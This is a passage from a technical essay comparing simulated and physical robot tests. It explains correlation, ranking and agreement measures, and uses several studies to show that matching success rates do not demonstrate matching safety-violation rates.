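The bracketed term is 1 if the simulator puts policies $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. For each policy, the formula takes the largest difference in real rates between it and any policy the simulator misorders it against. It then averages these differences over all policies. The best score is zero. MMRV uses only the order of the simulated rates, not their size.

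The mean bias is the average of the signed differences, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - y_i)$. A negative value means the simulator understates violations. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so testers should also report the mean absolute error, which leaves out the signs.

| Measure | Uneven | Halving | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson $r$ | 0.84 | 1 | −1 |
| Spearman $\rho$ | 0.8 | 1 | −1 |
| MMRV | 0.05 | 0 | 0.25 |
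| Mean bias (percentage points) | −10 | −12.5 | 0 |
| Mean absolute error (percentage points) | 10 | 12.5 | 20 |

The uneven simulator ranks policies B and C in the wrong order, and their real rates differ by 10 percentage points. Each has a maximum rank violation of 0.10 and the other two policies have none, so the mean (MMRV) is 0.05.

The halving simulator gets perfect scores for correlation and ranking, although every rate it gives is half the real one. A developer could use it to choose the right policy, but an estimate of how many broken glasses a canteen should expect would be wrong by a factor of two, and the average error would be larger than with the uneven simulator. Doubling the simulated rates would fix this, but the factor cannot be worked out from the correlation. The developer has to estimate it from the physical rates and then check that it holds for policies and tasks not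 used in the estimate.

The reversed simulator has no bias but gets every comparison wrong, so a matching average rate is also weak evidence by itself.

Some of these measures are hard to interpret when violations are rare. Suppose the four real rates were 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% and 2%, and a simulator reversed them. The MMRV would be only 0.0125, which looks excellent next to published values, because MMRV cannot exceed the largest difference between two real rates. The mean bias would again be zero. At rates this low, ratios are more informative than differences. If the simulator predicts 0.5% and the real rate is 2%, the error is only 1.5 percentage points, but the robot drops things four times as often as predicted.

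If a simulator finds no violations for any policy, as happened in Peng and colleagues' Clutter tasks, $r$ is undefined because the simulated rates don't vary and the formula divides by zero. With the original four real rates, this simulator's MMRV would be 0.15, which is better than the reversed simulator's score even though this simulator provides no information about the policies.

### The Habitat study

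In 2020, Kadian and colleagues judged the Habitat simulator using Pearson's $r$, which they called the Sim-vs-Real Correlation Coefficient (SRCC). They trained nine navigation policies in simulation, varying the input (colour images, depth images, or depth estimated from colour) and the simulator settings. Each policy had to drive a small wheeled robot to a point given as a distance and a direction, and stop within 20 centimetres of it.

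The test room measured 6.5 by 10 metres and had cardboard obstacles in three layouts. The researchers scanned each layout into the simulator. Every policy drove five routes per layout, three times each, in simulation and on the robot. The 405 physical runs took about 40 hours.

The first simulator settings tested came from the 2019 Habitat Challenge, a competition held entirely in simulation. With these settings, the correlation between simulated and physical success rates was 0.18. All but one of the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, yet their success on the robot varied widely. The correlation was 0.60 for a second score, which also rewards short routes.

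One cause was that a simulated robot slid along a wall when it hit one, instead of stopping. The policies had learned by trial and error to use this. A robot could drive into an obstacle and slide round to the other side, and the simulator recorded the distance travelled as the straight line between the two points, even if that line ran through the obstacle. On the physical robot, bump sensors forced a stop at the first contact. One policy that used estimated depth tied for second out of nine on the route score in simulation but came sixth on the robot.

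Kadian and colleagues then searched for better simulator settings by testing eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements, each with sliding on and off. The best combination was no sliding and no movement error. With these settings, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.844 for success and from 0.60 to 0.875 for the route score. The simulator ordered five of the 36 possible pairs of policies wrongly on the route score, down from nine.

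The other measures improved as well. MMRV, calculated from the published average route scores (on a scale of 0 to 1), fell from about 0.11 under the challenge settings to 0.04 after the search. The mean bias went from +0.10 to −0.05, so the simulator overestimated the policies' scores on average before the search and slightly underestimated them afterwards.

This result is encouraging for simulation because one identifiable error explained much of the disagreement and was easy to remove, but it also raises a safety concern. Collisions had almost no consequences in the simulator, so the policies learned to collide. This showed up in the success rates only because contact stopped the physical robot. If the robot had been able to scrape along the cardboard and keep going, the simulated and real success rates might have agreed well even though it hit walls in many runs.

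### Tuning and validating on the same trials

Kadian and colleagues treat simulator design as an optimisation problem in which they choose the settings that give the highest correlation with the physical results. They scored all 22 combinations of settings against the same physical runs, then reported the best combination's correlation on those runs. This figure is likely to be too high, because the search can pick up chance features of those runs as well as real improvements.

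Suppose a tester compares 22 simulators with the same kind of data from nine policies, and the simulators have no relation to reality or to one another. By a rough calculation, the best of them has about a 60% chance of a correlation above 0.6, but only about a 5% chance of reaching 0.844. Habitat's settings were variants of one simulator, so picking the best of them benefits less from luck than picking the best of 22 unrelated simulators. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement, but it may explain part of it.

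It also matters what the search changed. Turning off sliding would have been justified without any physical results, because the real robot stops when it hits something. The choice of zero movement error is harder to defend. Real robots never move exactly as commanded, and Kadian and colleagues suggest that their model of the error may not have matched the real conditions. Removing a bad error model may have made the simulator more accurate. But a setting can also score best because it compensates for another mistake in the simulator, and such a setting may fail in a different room.

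The standard remedy is to keep some physical trials out of the tuning. A developer could choose the settings with six policies and two room layouts, then report the agreement for the other three policies in the third layout. It is even better to tune on a different kind of data. Li and colleagues, for example, replayed recorded commands from existing demonstrations and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated arm's joints until the arm followed the recorded path. They did not use success rates in that fit, so the later comparison of success rates was a fairer test of the simulator.

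Tuning a simulator for correlation has further drawbacks if the goal is a safety claim. The halving simulator already has the highest possible correlation, so tuning it for correlation would not reduce its error. A developer who tunes for correlation in task success may also make collisions or contact forces less accurate without noticing, because the tuning doesn't take them into account.

### SIMPLER and the case for ranking

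Li and colleagues built SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of two common robot test setups, and compared it with physical tests in about 1,500 rollouts in total. They wanted to give researchers an easily obtained indication of whether a change has improved a policy. They state that they were not trying to reproduce a policy's physical behaviour exactly or to replace physical tests, and their choice of measures follows from that aim.

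"Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation" gives two objections to relying on Pearson's $r$. It penalises a simulator that ranks every policy correctly if the relationship between simulated and real performance is not linear. It can also change drastically with small random differences between policies that perform about equally well on the robot. Ordinary rank correlation solves only the first problem, because it treats a swap between near-equal policies like any other swap. Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) solves both, because it weights each swap by the difference between the two policies' performance on the robot.

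The comparison on one of the two robots covered six policies on three tasks: picking up a can, moving one object near another, and opening or closing a drawer. It used two ways of handling the simulator's images. One pastes the simulated arm and objects onto a photograph of the real scene and copies real textures onto them. The other varies the colours, lighting and background at random and averages the results.

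| Task | $r$, matched images | $r$, varied images | MMRV, matched images | MMRV, varied images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a can | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Move one object near another | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Open or close a drawer | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Average | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

The policies and physical results were the same in both cases, so the choice of images alone determined how well the simulator predicted the results for the drawer. Agreement on one task is therefore weak evidence of agreement on another, even with the same robot and simulator.

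Another of their experiments shows that a ranking measure can reveal little about absolute error. They tested three policies on the drawer tasks in seven versions of the simulated scene, which differed in the parts matched to the photographs. The MMRV was 0.087 in five of the versions, but the average gap between simulated and physical success rates in those five ranged from 0.20 to 0.33. A developer who looked only at the MMRV would have had no reason to choose one of the five over another.

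Li and colleagues also varied physical properties that they had only estimated, including the weight of the can and the friction of the gripper and the drawer. Success rates changed by up to 15%, but the correlation stayed high and the MMRV low. Researchers can therefore compare policies without measuring friction precisely, but a developer making a claim about dropped glasses can't use a high correlation to confirm that the simulator's friction is right.

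### What recent studies correlate

Several later studies also report both a correlation and a measure of ranking. *PolaRiS* builds its simulated scenes from short videos of real scenes. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) automates more of that process and includes tasks with drawers and tasks with two arms. *MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026) tests policies in a very large collection of generated homes and other interiors.

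| Study | Policies | Score | Pearson $r$ | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (SIMPLER) | Six, on three tasks | Success rate | 0.92 on average | MMRV 0.056 |
| *PolaRiS* | Four or five, in six environments | Progress from 0 to 1 | 0.9 on average, 0.81 at worst | High agreement, by its own account |
| Ranawaka and colleagues (SimFoundry) | Five on four tasks, three on three harder ones | Success rate | 0.911 on average | MMRV 0.018 |
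| Kim and colleagues (MolmoSpaces) | Policies with published physical results | Success in simulation, partial success on robots | 0.96 for picking up objects | Spearman 0.98 |

*WorldComposer* (Lu, Shen et al., 2026) also reports a strong correlation between simulated and physical success rates. The comparison covered four policies on tasks that include cloth and liquids, with 100 simulated and 20 physical trials per configuration.

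All of these figures concern success or progress towards it. They are good evidence that a modern simulator can help a developer choose the more capable of two policies. None covers drops, collisions or excessive force, and a high correlation for success does not imply a high correlation for violations.

The figures are also less comparable than they look because Kim and colleagues did not run matched trials. Their physical results for picking up objects come from 752 tests in RoboArena, a project in which many laboratories test the same policies on their own robots. The high correlation shows that policies that do well in the simulated homes also do well in real laboratories with different objects and furniture, but it can't show whether any particular scene behaves as it would in reality. Kim and colleagues had fewer physical tests for opening and closing things, and the correlations there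 were positive but less certain.

The *PolaRiS* result depends on giving each policy a short round of further training before the simulated test. One-tenth of the training data is simulated, so that the policy gets used to how the simulator looks. When Ranawaka and colleagues ran *PolaRiS* on their own tasks without this training, its average correlation was about 0.32 at most, more than 0.59 below SimFoundry's. They were comparing a competitor with their own system, but *PolaRiS* also describes the correlation without the extra training as too low to rank policies accurately.

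Retraining is reasonable for research, but it changes the policy, and a safety case has to account for that. If the simulated results come from the retrained policy but the canteen gets the original, the results are not about the robot in the canteen. A few hundred training steps raise the correlation, but too many lower it again. A developer who chooses the number of steps by looking at the physical results is tuning on the validation data, as in the Habitat study.

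The choice of score also affects the correlation. Ranawaka and colleagues raised their average correlation from 0.90 to 0.95 by scoring the stages of a task separately. Partial credit gives more information per rollout than a pass or fail.

Some comparisons found much weaker agreement. *PolaRiS* also scored its policies on LIBERO, a widely used simulated benchmark, and the scores correlated poorly with performance on the robot. The ranking was also poor in an open-source video model, which predicts the camera images instead of calculating the physics, with an MMRV of 0.22.

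### How far to trust a correlation

A correlation from a handful of policies is very uncertain. The usual way to calculate the uncertainty is Fisher's transformation, which turns $r$ into a quantity with a roughly normal distribution:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}.$$

The 95% interval for $z$ is $z \pm 1.96/\sqrt{n-3}$, and applying $r = \tanh(z)$ to both ends gives the interval for the correlation. For Habitat after the search over settings, $r = 0.844$ and $n = 9$, so $z = 1.23$ and the standard error is 0.41. The interval for $z$ runs from 0.43 to 2.04, which gives correlations from 0.41 to 0.97. For the original correlation of 0.18, the interval runs from −0.55 to 0.75. The two intervals overlap, but the difference between the correlations is estimated somewhat more precisely than the overlap suggests, because both use the same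 policies and physical runs. Neither interval accounts for the search.

An observed correlation of 0.9 gives the following intervals:

| Number of policies | 95% interval for $r$ |
|---|---|
| 4 | −0.45 to 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.09 to 0.99 |
| 9 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 0.96 |

Here $n$ is the number of policies, so a thousand more rollouts of the same four policies would leave the interval unchanged. With three policies, as in SimFoundry's harder tasks, the formula divides by zero. Three pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers have a correlation above 0.9 about one time in seven.

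Averaging the correlation over several tasks makes it steadier, but less so when the same few policies appear in each task than when the policies differ. Fisher's formula also assumes that the policies are independent draws from one population, but in practice they are often related. In SIMPLER's comparison, for example, three of the six policies were the same network at different stages of training.

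#### A narrow range of policies

The correlation depends on how much the policies' real rates differ, as well as on how accurate the simulator is. Suppose a simulator's rates are typically off by 5 percentage points, in random directions, whichever policies are tested. If the policies' real rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, the correlation will be about 0.97. If the standard deviation is 5 points, it will be about 0.71, and if it is 2 points, about 0.37.

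Researchers can therefore raise a correlation by including a very bad policy. SIMPLER's comparison included a network from the very beginning of its training, which almost any simulator would rank near the bottom. Including such a policy is legitimate if the purpose is to distinguish weak policies from strong ones. A developer choosing between two good policies needs to know the correlation among good policies, which is probably lower.

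Simulated scores can also fall within a narrow range. In the LIBERO comparison, nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95% in simulation after extra training for it, but their performance on the robot ranged from poor to very good. Habitat's original settings had the same problem, with simulated success rates close to 100%.

Violation rates are likely to fall in a narrow range, because developers don't usually propose a robot that drops something in every second rollout. This makes noise in the physical tests more damaging. If each policy has $m$ physical rollouts, a typical rate of $p$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between the policies' true rates, even a perfect simulator with unlimited rollouts will on average reach a correlation of only about

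$$r_{\max} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + p(1-p)/m}}.$$

For success rates around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across policies, 20 physical rollouts per policy limit the correlation between simulated and physical rates to about 0.87. For violation rates around 5% with a standard deviation of 2 points, the same number of rollouts limits the correlation to about 0.38, and raising that limit to 0.9 would take about 500 physical rollouts per policy. A low correlation between violation rates can therefore come from a poor simulator or from too few physical trials, so testers should calculate the limit before concluding that the simulator is poor.

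#### Pooled tasks

Researchers sometimes pool results from several tasks into one correlation to get more data points. Suppose three policies violate a rule in 5%, 10% and 15% of physical rollouts when they carry plates, and in 60%, 65% and 70% when they carry soup. The simulator gives 15%, 10% and 5% for the plates and 70%, 65% and 60% for the soup. It reverses the order of the policies within each task, so $r = -1$ for each task, but the correlation across all six points is $r = 0.96$.

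The pooled correlation is high because the simulator correctly predicts that soup is harder to carry than plates. That may help in deciding which tasks to give the robot, but not in choosing a policy. Testers should report the correlation within each task as well as the pooled one. They should also avoid putting the number of cells into Fisher's formula as if the cells were independent. Peng and colleagues' twelve cells, for instance, come from only three policies.

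### Agreement on single rollouts

All the measures so far compare rates, which can match even if the violations occur from different starting positions. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 pairs of rollouts, each pair from the same start, and finds ten violations in simulation and ten on hardware, with only one pair in common:

| | Violation on hardware | No violation on hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Violation in simulation | $a = 1$ | $b = 9$ (false alarms) |
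| No violation in simulation | $c = 9$ (missed failures) | $d = 981$ |

Both violation rates are 1%, so the bias is zero. The simulator and the robot agree in $a + d = 982$ pairs, or 98.2%, but the simulator missed nine of the ten real failures.

The agreement is high because almost every rollout is safe. Percentage agreement is close to useless when violations are rare. Two sets of ten violations scattered at random would agree in about 98.0% of pairs, and a simulator that predicted no violations would agree in 99% and miss every violation.

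The share of real failures that the simulator predicted, $a/(a+c)$, matters most for safety. Here it is 10%, with a 95% interval from about 0.3% to 45% because there were only ten real failures. The other 990 of the thousand pairs, which were safe on hardware, don't affect this figure, though they do affect the number of false alarms. The share of simulated violations that also occur on hardware, $a/(a+b)$, is 10% as well.

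The phi coefficient combines the four numbers:

$$\phi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}} = \frac{981 - 81}{\sqrt{10 \times 990 \times 10 \times 990}} \approx 0.09.$$

The phi coefficient is Pearson's $r$ applied to verdicts of 0 and 1. A value of 0 means the simulated verdict carries no information about the physical one, and 1 means perfect agreement. A phi of 0.09 describes this simulator much more fairly than 98.2% agreement does. The same correlation determines how many physical trials a developer can save by simulating.

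However, phi treats missed failures and false alarms alike, which a safety case usually should not do. Suppose a more cautious simulator reports 50 violations in the 1,000 rollouts, including all ten that occur on hardware. It has no missed failures and 40 false alarms, so its phi is only 0.44. Yet it would be very useful to a developer who has time to check 50 table layouts on the robot. Testers should therefore report the full two-by-two table, so that readers can calculate the right figure for a particular claim.

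Some of the missed failures may be due to chance, which the tester can check by repeating the simulated runs from the same 1,000 starts. If eight of the ten simulated violations recur, but the simulator shares only one violation with the robot, something in the simulator is wrong. If only one recurs, and repeated physical runs vary as much, even a perfect simulator could predict how often the robot drops a glass but not which glass it will drop.

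## Why matching success rates do not show matching safety

Almost all published correlations between simulators and robots are for success rates. In an August 2026 comparison of matched trials, Peng and colleagues also correlated violation rates. The correlation between simulated and physical rates was 0.91 for success, 0.88 for safe success (completing the task without a violation) and 0.09 for violations. The simulator would count as good by the usual test, which is based on success, but its violation rates were almost unrelated to the robot's.

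### The twelve cells

The comparison used the three strongest fine-tuned policies in the benchmark: π0.5, π0 and GR00T N1.6 (a VLA from NVIDIA). Each policy controlled a Franka arm on two kinds of task. In Clutter, it had to take an object out of crowded tableware, and in Cabinet, it had to move an object that was blocking a drawer and open the drawer. Knocking over or dropping anything was a violation in both.

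Each policy ran 30 times in each task's unchanged scene and 30 times in a shifted one, both in simulation and on the robot. Of each 30 shifted rollouts, 15 used a recoloured target and the other 15 used moved objects. The twelve cells therefore contain 720 rollouts, half of them physical. The table lists violations and successes out of 30, added up from the published outcome counts.

| Task and condition | Policy | Violations, simulated | Violations, robot | Successes, simulated | Successes, robot |
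|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clutter, unchanged | π0.5 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 26 |
| | π0 | 0 | 0 | 23 | 20 |
| | GR00T | 0 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Clutter, shifted | π0.5 | 0 | 17 | 18 | 27 |
| | π0 | 0 | 20 | 15 | 18 |
| | GR00T | 0 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Cabinet, unchanged | π0.5 | 6 | 4 | 13 | 16 |
| | π0 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 8 |
| | GR00T | 12 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Cabinet, shifted | π0.5 | 4 | 19 | 8 | 5 |
| | π0 | 6 | 14 | 1 | 2 |
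| | GR00T | 9 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| All cells (of 360) | | 46 | 123 | 131 | 134 |

The averages, and any other figures in this comparison that Peng and colleagues do not report, are calculated from these counts. The average success rate was 36.4% in simulation and 37.2% on the robot. The average violation rate was 12.8% in simulation and 34.2% on the robot, so the simulator understated violations by a factor of about 2.7. Success rates in simulation and on the robot were within 10 percentage points in nine of the twelve cells. Violation rates were that close in only three cells, two of which had no violations in simulation or on the robot.

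The shifted Clutter scenes show the problem most clearly. On the robot, recolouring or moving the objects barely changed successes (50 out of 90 before, 49 after), but violations rose from 4 to 53. In the simulator, successes fell from 57 to 41 and violations stayed at zero. A developer relying on the simulator would have expected the shift to make the robot less capable and would not have expected the rise in violations.

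Physical success rates would not have revealed the problem either. In the shifted scenes, π0.5 completed the task in 27 of 30 physical rollouts, one more than in the unchanged scene, but it committed a violation in 14 of those 27.

### How the correlation comes to 0.09

The violation counts average 3.83 per cell in simulation and 10.25 on the robot. (Counts give the same correlation as rates, because every cell has 30 rollouts.) Pearson's formula gives

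$$r = \frac{36.5}{\sqrt{217.7 \times 746.3}} \approx 0.09.$$

A cell adds to the numerator if its two counts are both above average or both below, and subtracts from it if one is above and the other below. The numerator of 36.5 is what remains after large contributions cancel:

| Cells | Contribution to the numerator |
|---|---|
| Clutter, unchanged | +102.5 |
| Clutter, shifted | −85.3 |
| Cabinet, unchanged | +42.0 |
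| Cabinet, shifted | −22.7 |

Across the six unchanged cells, simulated and physical violations have a correlation of 0.79, because Clutter had few of both and Cabinet had more. Across the six shifted cells, the correlation is −0.80. Six cells from three policies are far too few for a reliable estimate, and this split was chosen after seeing the results. But the totals also show a much larger gap in the shifted scenes. The unchanged scenes had 27 simulated and 33 physical violations in 180 rollouts each, while the shifted scenes had 19 and 90. The shifted scenes therefore account for 71 of the 77 violations by which the simulator fell short.

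So this simulator may have been reasonably good at predicting the overall level of violations in the original scenes but poor at predicting how violations change when the scene changes. That would be a serious weakness, because testing many different scenes is one of the main reasons to simulate.

#### Which policy is safer

In all four settings, the three policies ranked in the same order by rate of safe success in simulation and on the robot. Violation rates matched less well. In six pairs of policies, all in Cabinet, one policy had a lower violation rate than the other in simulation, but that policy also had the lower rate on the robot in only two of the six. In the shifted Cabinet scene, the order by violation rate was exactly reversed. Peng and colleagues conclude that simulation predicts which policy is safer but not how unsafe it is. The first half of that conclusion is true only if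 "safer" means a higher rate of safe success.

The difference matters for choosing a policy. Across all four settings, GR00T had about twice the violation rate of π0.5 in simulation (17.5% against 8.3%). On the robot, the rates were 37.5% for GR00T, 33.3% for π0.5 and 31.7% for π0, which are barely distinguishable with 120 rollouts per policy.

Safe success correlates well mainly because it is close to plain success. In the simulator, 127 of the 131 successful rollouts were also safe. Safe success is also zero both when a robot leaves the cup where it is and when it knocks the cup over and then stops. On hardware, 91 of the 123 violations occurred in rollouts that failed, so the measure scored them the same as harmless failures. Safe success is a sensible measure of how useful a policy is, but it cannot show how often a robot does damage.

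### What zero violations in 90 rollouts can show

The simulator found no violations in the 90 shifted Clutter rollouts. Zero observed violations do not mean a violation rate of zero, and there is a standard way to work out how high the rate could still be. If each rollout has a violation with probability $p$, independently of the others, then the chance of seeing none in $n$ rollouts is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ for which that chance is only 5%:

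$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For $n = 90$ the bound is about 3.3%. For large $n$ it is close to $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the violation rate differs between policies, as it probably does here, the bound still holds for the average rate.

| Rollouts without a violation | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
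| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 90 | 3.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

The robot's violation rate in the same cells was 53 out of 90, or 59%, with a 95% interval of roughly 48% to 69% if the rollouts are independent. That is about 18 times the bound. There is no mistake in the calculation, which puts a limit on the simulator's own violation rate $V_s$. The developer needs a limit on the robot's rate, $V_r$. If $\hat{V}_s$ is the rate observed in $n$ simulated rollouts, its average squared error as an estimate of the robot's rate is

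$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{V}_s - V_r)^2\big] = (V_s - V_r)^2 + \frac{V_s(1-V_s)}{n}.$$

Running more simulation rollouts reduces only the second term. The first term, the square of the sim-to-real gap in violation rates, stays the same. With a large enough $n$, the developer gets a very narrow interval around the wrong value.

The Clutter tasks in Peng and colleagues' main simulated benchmark ran for 5,775 rollouts without a violation, which gives an upper bound of 0.05% on the violation rate. A developer who had only this figure would have had strong statistical grounds for confidence, but 30 physical rollouts in a shifted scene would have been enough to show that something was wrong. The simulated rollouts cover many more scenes and policies than the hardware comparison, so the simulated and hardware rates are not directly comparable.

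The same bound is much more useful for physical rollouts, but it covers only the conditions tested. On the robot, π0.5 had no violations in 30 rollouts of the unchanged Clutter scene, which bounds its violation rate there at 9.5%. It had violations in 17 of 30 rollouts in the shifted scenes. The first 30 rollouts all repeated one setup, so both results can be correct.

### Why the two kinds of agreement separate

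Success and safety can depend on different parts of the physics. To succeed in Clutter, the robot has to grasp the target and lift it. Whether it commits a violation also depends on how the back of its hand, its forearm and the held object affect nearby cups. A simulator that models the grasp well but sideways bumps badly will still give the right success rate, as long as bumping a cup doesn't stop the robot from finishing.

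Feedback also protects success from simulator errors much more than it protects safety. A policy that watches the scene through cameras can miss a cup, see that it has missed and try again, so a small error in the simulated friction or arm motion may only delay success by a second or two. A violation still counts even if the robot corrects it afterwards, for example by standing up a glass it knocked over.

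The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) describes several ways a policy can succeed on hardware as it did in simulation but be less safe. It may place objects accurately while exceeding force limits. It may avoid collisions but have less room to recover from a mistake. A safety mechanism may also intervene too late on the real robot. The survey presents these as possibilities and does not measure how often they occur.

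*SafeManip* (2026), which monitors simulated household tasks for violations of safety rules, reviews many simulation platforms and finds that their evaluations focus on whether the robot reaches the goal. Developers are therefore likely to notice and correct errors that lower the success rate, but they could miss for years an error that only makes cups harder to knock over.

#### Equal success with unequal safety

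Hardware results alone show that a success rate can't substitute for a violation rate. *OopsieVerse* (2026) adds a model of damage to existing simulators, so that objects lose "health" when a robot hits, heats or wets them. Its developers trained one policy on ordinary demonstrations and another only on demonstrations in which no object lost much health. They then ran each policy for 20 trials on a real Franka arm, which had to put a cereal box on a shelf without toppling fragile objects and pour water without wetting a laptop.

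| | Trained on ordinary demonstrations | Trained on low-damage demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 70% | 75% |
| Completed it safely | 5% | 65% |
| Behaved unsafely | 75% | 15% |

The two policies' success rates differ by one trial in 20, but the first policy behaves unsafely five times as often. Any prediction of violations based on success rate alone would be almost the same for both policies, so it would be badly wrong for at least one of them.

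*SafeLoop* (2026) similarly reports that a single policy can be made safer without succeeding more often. It adds a component that detects developing hazards and moves the arm back to an earlier safe position. In three physical tasks with 25 rollouts each, this reduced hazards by about 78% on average and left the success rate about the same.

Both studies also provide evidence in favour of simulation. The damage scores in *OopsieVerse* came from a simulator, and training on them made the physical robot safer. The part of *SafeLoop* that decides when to go back was trained in simulation and used unchanged on the robot, although the part that recognises hazards needed labelled real images. Simulated hazards must therefore have something in common with real ones. But a training signal can be useful when it is only roughly right, whereas a safety claim usually requires knowing how often unsafe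 events occur, which neither study set out to predict. *OopsieVerse* could not measure the same quantity in simulation and on the physical robot, because real objects have no health score, so it judged physical safety by looking for broken objects, spills and unsafe contact.

#### Rare events, zeros and averages

Chance does not explain the correlation of 0.09. Violations were common on Peng and colleagues' robot, and their rate ranged from 0% to 70% across cells. By a rough calculation, a perfect simulator with the same 30 rollouts per cell would have reached a correlation of about 0.93. Chance is a difficulty for robots that are nearly ready for use, because violations are usually rarer than failures and their measured rates are therefore more affected by it.

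The simulated violation count was zero in all six Clutter cells, so it can't correlate with anything there. This is only part of the explanation, because the correlation is just 0.02 across the six Cabinet cells, where simulated violations did vary.

Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. In the unchanged Cabinet scene, the simulator recorded 27 violations in 90 rollouts and the robot 29, but the simulator overstated violations for π0.5 and π0 and recorded little more than half as many as the robot did for GR00T. Success rates in simulation and on the robot likewise differ by less than one percentage point on average, but by about 10 points in a typical cell and by 30 points for π0.5 in shifted Clutter.

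The errors do not always cancel. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) compared five policies on a low-cost arm and in a simulated copy of its setup. The simulator ranked the policies in the same order as the real arm did (Spearman correlation 1, MMRV 0), but it overstated every policy's success rate, by 9 to 31 percentage points. In three of the four tasks, a rollout counts as a failure if the robot moves any other object by more than an inch. The real arm may therefore have failed more often because it disturbed other objects, because it missed grasps, or both. When the definition of success includes a safety requirement, the success rate alone can't separate safety failures from other failures.

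### How far to trust the comparison

Peng and colleagues describe their hardware trials as an initial study, not a calibrated prediction of real-world safety.

The most important difference is that an operator judged the physical rollouts and a monitor judged the simulated ones. In Clutter's dry tasks, the monitor does not count it as a violation if a cup lands upright on the table or tilts by less than 45°. If the operator recorded either as a violation, the physical and simulated counts used different criteria.

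The operator's strictness can't easily explain the whole difference. Using the same standard, the operator recorded only four violations in 90 rollouts of the unchanged Clutter scene, but 53 when the objects were recoloured or moved. These changes may still have mostly caused events that the operator counts and the monitor ignores, such as cups dropped from a small height. Rescoring the logged simulated rollouts with a stricter rule would settle this. If the stricter rule found many violations, the fault might lie in the definition of a violation rather than in the simulator's physics.

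The shifts may also have differed between the simulator and the physical test. In the Clutter example that Peng and colleagues give, the simulated objects move by about 2.5 centimetres. If the operator moved the real cups further, or closer together, the physical test was harder. But this can't explain the whole difference in violations, because half of the shifted rollouts only changed the target's appearance. Even if every rollout with moved objects had ended in a violation, at least eight of the 53 violations occurred in the 45 rollouts with a recoloured target. That is a rate of at least 18%, compared with 4% in the unchanged scene and zero in the simulator.

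Each task had only one physical scene, which approximately matched the simulated one. A bowl placed a centimetre too close to the target on the real table would have raised the number of violations in all 30 rollouts of a cell. The 360 physical rollouts are therefore much weaker evidence than 360 independent rollouts would be, and the comparison provides little evidence about other scenes, tasks or simulators.

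The twelve cells aren't independent either, since they share three policies and two scenes. Treating them as independent makes the 95% intervals too narrow, and gives −0.51 to 0.63 for the violation correlation and 0.71 to 0.98 for the success correlation. The results are compatible with a moderate positive correlation between violation rates in simulation and on hardware, so they can't establish Peng and colleagues' claim that the two "show no association at all".

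The exact value of 0.09 therefore deserves little weight. The counterexample in shifted Clutter is much more solid, because chance can't plausibly explain 0 violations in 90 in simulation and 53 in 90 on the physical robot. A developer who took the simulated zero as a forecast of the physical test would have been badly wrong, whether the cause was the physics, the images, the layout or the definition of a violation. Yet the simulator's success rates had a correlation of 0.91 with the robot's. This one case therefore refutes the inference from matching success to matching safety, although it can't show how often the inference fails.

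The finding that the same kinds of unsafe behaviour occur in simulation and on the robot also still holds. Peng and colleagues show GR00T opening the drawer only after knocking over the object in front of it in both settings. They write that "the unsafe outcomes recur; their frequency does not". If so, a simulator could still help developers discover what can go wrong, even if they can't use it to estimate how often. The evidence that the kinds of behaviour carry over is a few illustrated examples, much less than the evidence about the rates.

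### A navigation study with the opposite pattern

In another study, the success rate fell on hardware but a measure of safety stayed the same. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to drive a wheeled robot between cylindrical obstacles to a goal, using a method that penalises the worst runs more than the average ones. They tested the policy on a simulated TurtleBot3 and then, in 500 physical trials, on a larger robot, the Clearpath Jackal, in a laboratory with the same layout.

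| | Simulation | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| Collision rate | 1.7% | 8.0% |
| Safety rate, all runs | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| Safety rate, runs that ended in a collision | 94.4% | 91.0% |

He and colleagues see the nearly identical safety rates as a sign that the policy keeps its safety margins on a real robot. But the collision rate, which is the violation rate for this task, rose almost fivefold, although the simulated figure is imprecise, with a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points between training runs. The "safety rate" does not reflect this rise because it does not count collisions.

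At every recorded moment of a run, He and colleagues assume that the robot's sensor readings could be slightly wrong and compute the range of speeds and turning rates the policy might then choose. They take the lowest, middle and highest value of each, which gives nine combinations, and use a simple model of the robot's motion to check whether any combination would bring the robot too close to an obstacle before the next decision. The safety rate is the share of moments at which no combination would.

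A collision takes up only the last few moments of a run, so it hardly affects the safety rate, the share of moments counted as safe. Even in the physical runs that ended in a collision, 91% of moments counted as safe. If 20% of the physical runs had ended in a collision instead of 8%, the overall safety rate would still have been about 98%, assuming all runs were about equally long. In simulation, the rival method SAC-Lagrangian crashed in 36% of its runs but had a safety rate of 94.3%. Across the seven methods tested in simulation, collision rates ranged from 1.7% to 36%, while safety rates ranged only from 94.1% to 99.1%.

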